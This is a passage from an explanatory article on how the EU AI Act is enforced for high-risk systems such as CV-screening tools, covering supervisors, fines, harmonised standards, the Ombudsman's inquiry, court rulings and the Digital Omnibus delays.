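The first independent check of a self-assessed system comes after the sale, if at all. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on the market, can demand a provider's documentation and data sets, and in some cases its source code. EU law also lets them buy products under a false name and test them. An authority could buy a CV tool this way and test it on CVs with hidden text, but it would have to visit the supermarket chain to find out how well recruiters oversee the tool.

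The AI Office has taken over part of this work. Since July 2026 it has been the only supervisor of providers who build a system on their own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. This role excludes AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and most systems for police, border control, courts and finance. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. It would supervise a language-model developer that sold its own CV tool, but a national authority would supervise a software firm that built an identical tool on the same model. In both cases the supermarket chain would answer to a national authority, so one supervisor could examine the provider's part of the oversight arrangement and another the chain's.

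The AI Office can enter a company's premises, question its staff, order access to its systems and appoint outside experts. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating a hiring tool, can also see the documentation, but under the amended Article 77 they have to request it from the market surveillance authority. They keep any power that other laws give them to ask the company directly.

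Article 99 sets maximum fines of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the duties for high-risk systems, and 7.5 million euros or 1% for giving an authority misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, for which the lower applies. The Digital Omnibus extended this exception to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized company. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from 15 million euros to 3 million.

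How much these fines deter violations depends on what an authority can prove. It can easily show that logs are missing, but a provider accused of ineffective oversight can answer that it met the thresholds it set itself.

### What a harmonised standard changes

Harmonised standards could settle that argument either way, because the law presumes that providers who follow them comply with its requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). If the oversight standard let providers choose how many errors an overseer may miss, a provider that followed it could cite it to defend a lenient limit. If the standard set a strict limit, only providers that met that limit would benefit from the presumption.

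An authority could still use Article 82 of the Act, which lets it order corrective measures for a system that meets the requirements but presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to it. But an objection affects everyone who uses the standard, so it is poorly suited to dealing with a single bad CV tool.

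### Engineers and fundamental rights

EU product law has worked like this since 1985, and few people object to engineers setting the width of a test cylinder for toys. The objection to the AI standards is that they also cover fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that complained to the Ombudsman, argues that private bodies are writing rules with legal effect, and that the EU's principles of transparency, openness and accountability should therefore apply to them.

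Setting the pass mark for oversight requires a value judgment that engineering knowledge cannot settle. In the worked example, the recruiter's result depended on how many times worse a missed error is than a wrong override. An unelected committee that fixed this ratio would be deciding how much the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant should count against the harm from a wrong override.

The committee could avoid the question by letting providers choose the ratio. That would make the standard less political but less useful, because providers would decide how much the applicant's interests count. Making the standard more precise would therefore ease doubts about verification but invite more objections to its legitimacy. In its answer to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for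 standards. It pointed out that organisations such as the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, were taking part in the work.

The main reply to the objection is that the European Commission has the last word, and there are signs that its review is real. In its answer to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, without drafting or voting. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, how they fit together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty, because the standard treats "risk" differently from the Act.

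The checklist for the final review is stricter than anything in the Act. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. That is close to requiring that two assessors reach the same conclusion. Applied literally, the checklist would rule out a standard that let each provider choose its own threshold.

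But the Commission probably won't apply every item literally. Under another item, requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. Yet the Commission accepted the quality management standard, which is largely about how a company organises itself. The item would also be awkward for human oversight, which depends on the competence of people who don't work for the provider.

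The Commission also has limited control over the substance of standards. It says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Where the law requires only "appropriate" robustness, many different levels could match it.

If the standards are late or inadequate, for example because they don't sufficiently address fundamental rights, Article 41 lets the Commission issue common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. Member states vote on these specifications, which answers part of the objection about legitimacy. But in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any. It preferred to support the committee, perhaps with guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would not give providers the same legal protection as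 common specifications.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory says that industry, particularly large technology companies, dominates the standards committee. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts, citing a survey that the committee ran in spring 2025.

The survey can't quite establish that. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and cautions that they may not be representative. "More than half" of 146 means at least 74 people. People from outside industry could be only 38% of the committee if everyone who didn't answer came from industry, but would be at least 63% if none did. "Independents" is also a doubtful category, since a self-employed consultant may have a technology company as a client, which is why the campaign group wanted consultants to disclose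 their clients.

Better figures are hard to get. The European Commission says that it has no official statistics and that the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because writing a standard takes years of meetings and a large company can afford to send someone to all of them. The EU funds some of the organisations that counterbalance industry. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of about 1.37 million euros a year and ETUC 366,000, for all their standards work and not only AI. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.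 The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. The work does need expertise in attacking neural networks, but these reasons don't explain why companies should have much say in how many wrong rejections are acceptable.

### The Ombudsman's decision and the Court's ruling

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the matter in September 2025. On 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration, as recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more.

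She also suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). But her decision was about whether the Commission had behaved properly, and it can do that and still approve a standard with a weak test. By then, the Commission had completed its review of only one of the main AI standards.

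Part of the dispute concerned two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's monitoring of how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing these standards because they have legal effects, so the Commission must give access to those that form part of EU law.

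An applicant who believes that a CV tool treated her unfairly can therefore ask to see the standard the provider followed, but she can't use the ruling to see how the committee arrived at it. The European Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also argues that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, interprets the judgment differently, pointing out that the Court took no position on drafting documents, so a later court could still order their release.

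A pass mark is easiest to change while the standard that sets it is still a draft. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but the draft standard on human oversight cost more than 100 euros. Outsiders also can't read the discussions that would explain why the draft does or doesn't set a limit on missed errors.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. According to the recitals, standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities. The lawmakers thought that starting on time would have raised companies' costs without justification and put effective application at risk.

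| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law, with new AI rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development |
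| Maximum fines for small mid-caps | Higher of two figures | Lower of two figures |

According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had proposed that the dates when the duties begin should depend on the readiness of support such as standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The proposal would have spared providers from complying before they had standards to follow, but it would also have rewarded anyone on the committee who preferred delay. With fixed dates, the duties begin even if the robustness standard is missing. A recital says the Commission should have supporting measures in place in time, but that isn't binding.

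Besides the change in timing, machinery has moved to a part of the Act's product list for which Articles 8 to 15 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for AI to the EU's machinery regulation. These must "reflect" those articles and give a consistent level of protection. Until then, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards.

A factory robot should therefore still have to meet requirements for human oversight and robustness, but their wording hasn't been adopted yet. The list of articles the Commission must reflect includes those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. It doesn't include Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support. The robot's manufacturer could therefore design a good stop button, and the AI Act wouldn't require the factory to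 train anyone to use it, though workplace safety law may require something similar. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the Act's duties there.

The new rule on AI literacy, meaning what staff know about the systems they use, is a small example of a duty becoming harder to fail. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they must take measures to support it, and the article expressly doesn't require them to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. An inspector could have argued that a company fell short of the old standard if its staff misunderstood a tool, but now the company can respond by showing that it gave them a course. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

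### More time, or a law nobody could check

Supporters of the postponement can say that it gives engineers time to finish the tests, and that a gap between law and standards is normal for EU product rules. The quality management standard reached the Official Journal less than three months after the Omnibus took effect. Enforcing the duties in August 2026 would have left each provider and each national authority to guess what "appropriate" meant, and their guesses would have differed.

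Sceptics can answer that the lawmakers have confirmed their complaint. The standards committee began work in June 2021, and five years later the Official Journal had cited none of its standards for high-risk systems. The lawmakers could also have used the Omnibus to define effective oversight or require a test of it, but they left Articles 14 and 15 unchanged. They treated the problem as one of timing, although the experiments on overseers suggest that much of the difficulty is in human oversight itself. The committee may have needed years because the work is slow, or because it is trying to agree on something that no experiment can settle.

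Although the recitals confirm the sceptics' point that standards and authorities were not ready, this doesn't show that the requirements can't be checked. In 2021 an assessor could already have tested a stop button or attacked a CV tool, but she had no agreed pass mark. The finished standards will show whether the extra time produced one. The delay will have been useful if the oversight standard limits the errors that overseers may miss, or if the robustness standard sets a minimum for a particular kind of product. If both standards require providers to choose and justify their own figures, the extra 16 months for listed uses will mainly have produced more detailed instructions for paperwork.

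The delay will also have a lasting effect, because under Article 111 the high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can go on selling identical ones. A CV tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without anyone assessing it. Its provider would also have a reason not to redesign a poor oversight screen, because a significant change would bring the whole tool under the Act. Systems for public authorities, such as the risk scores used by Spain's police, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
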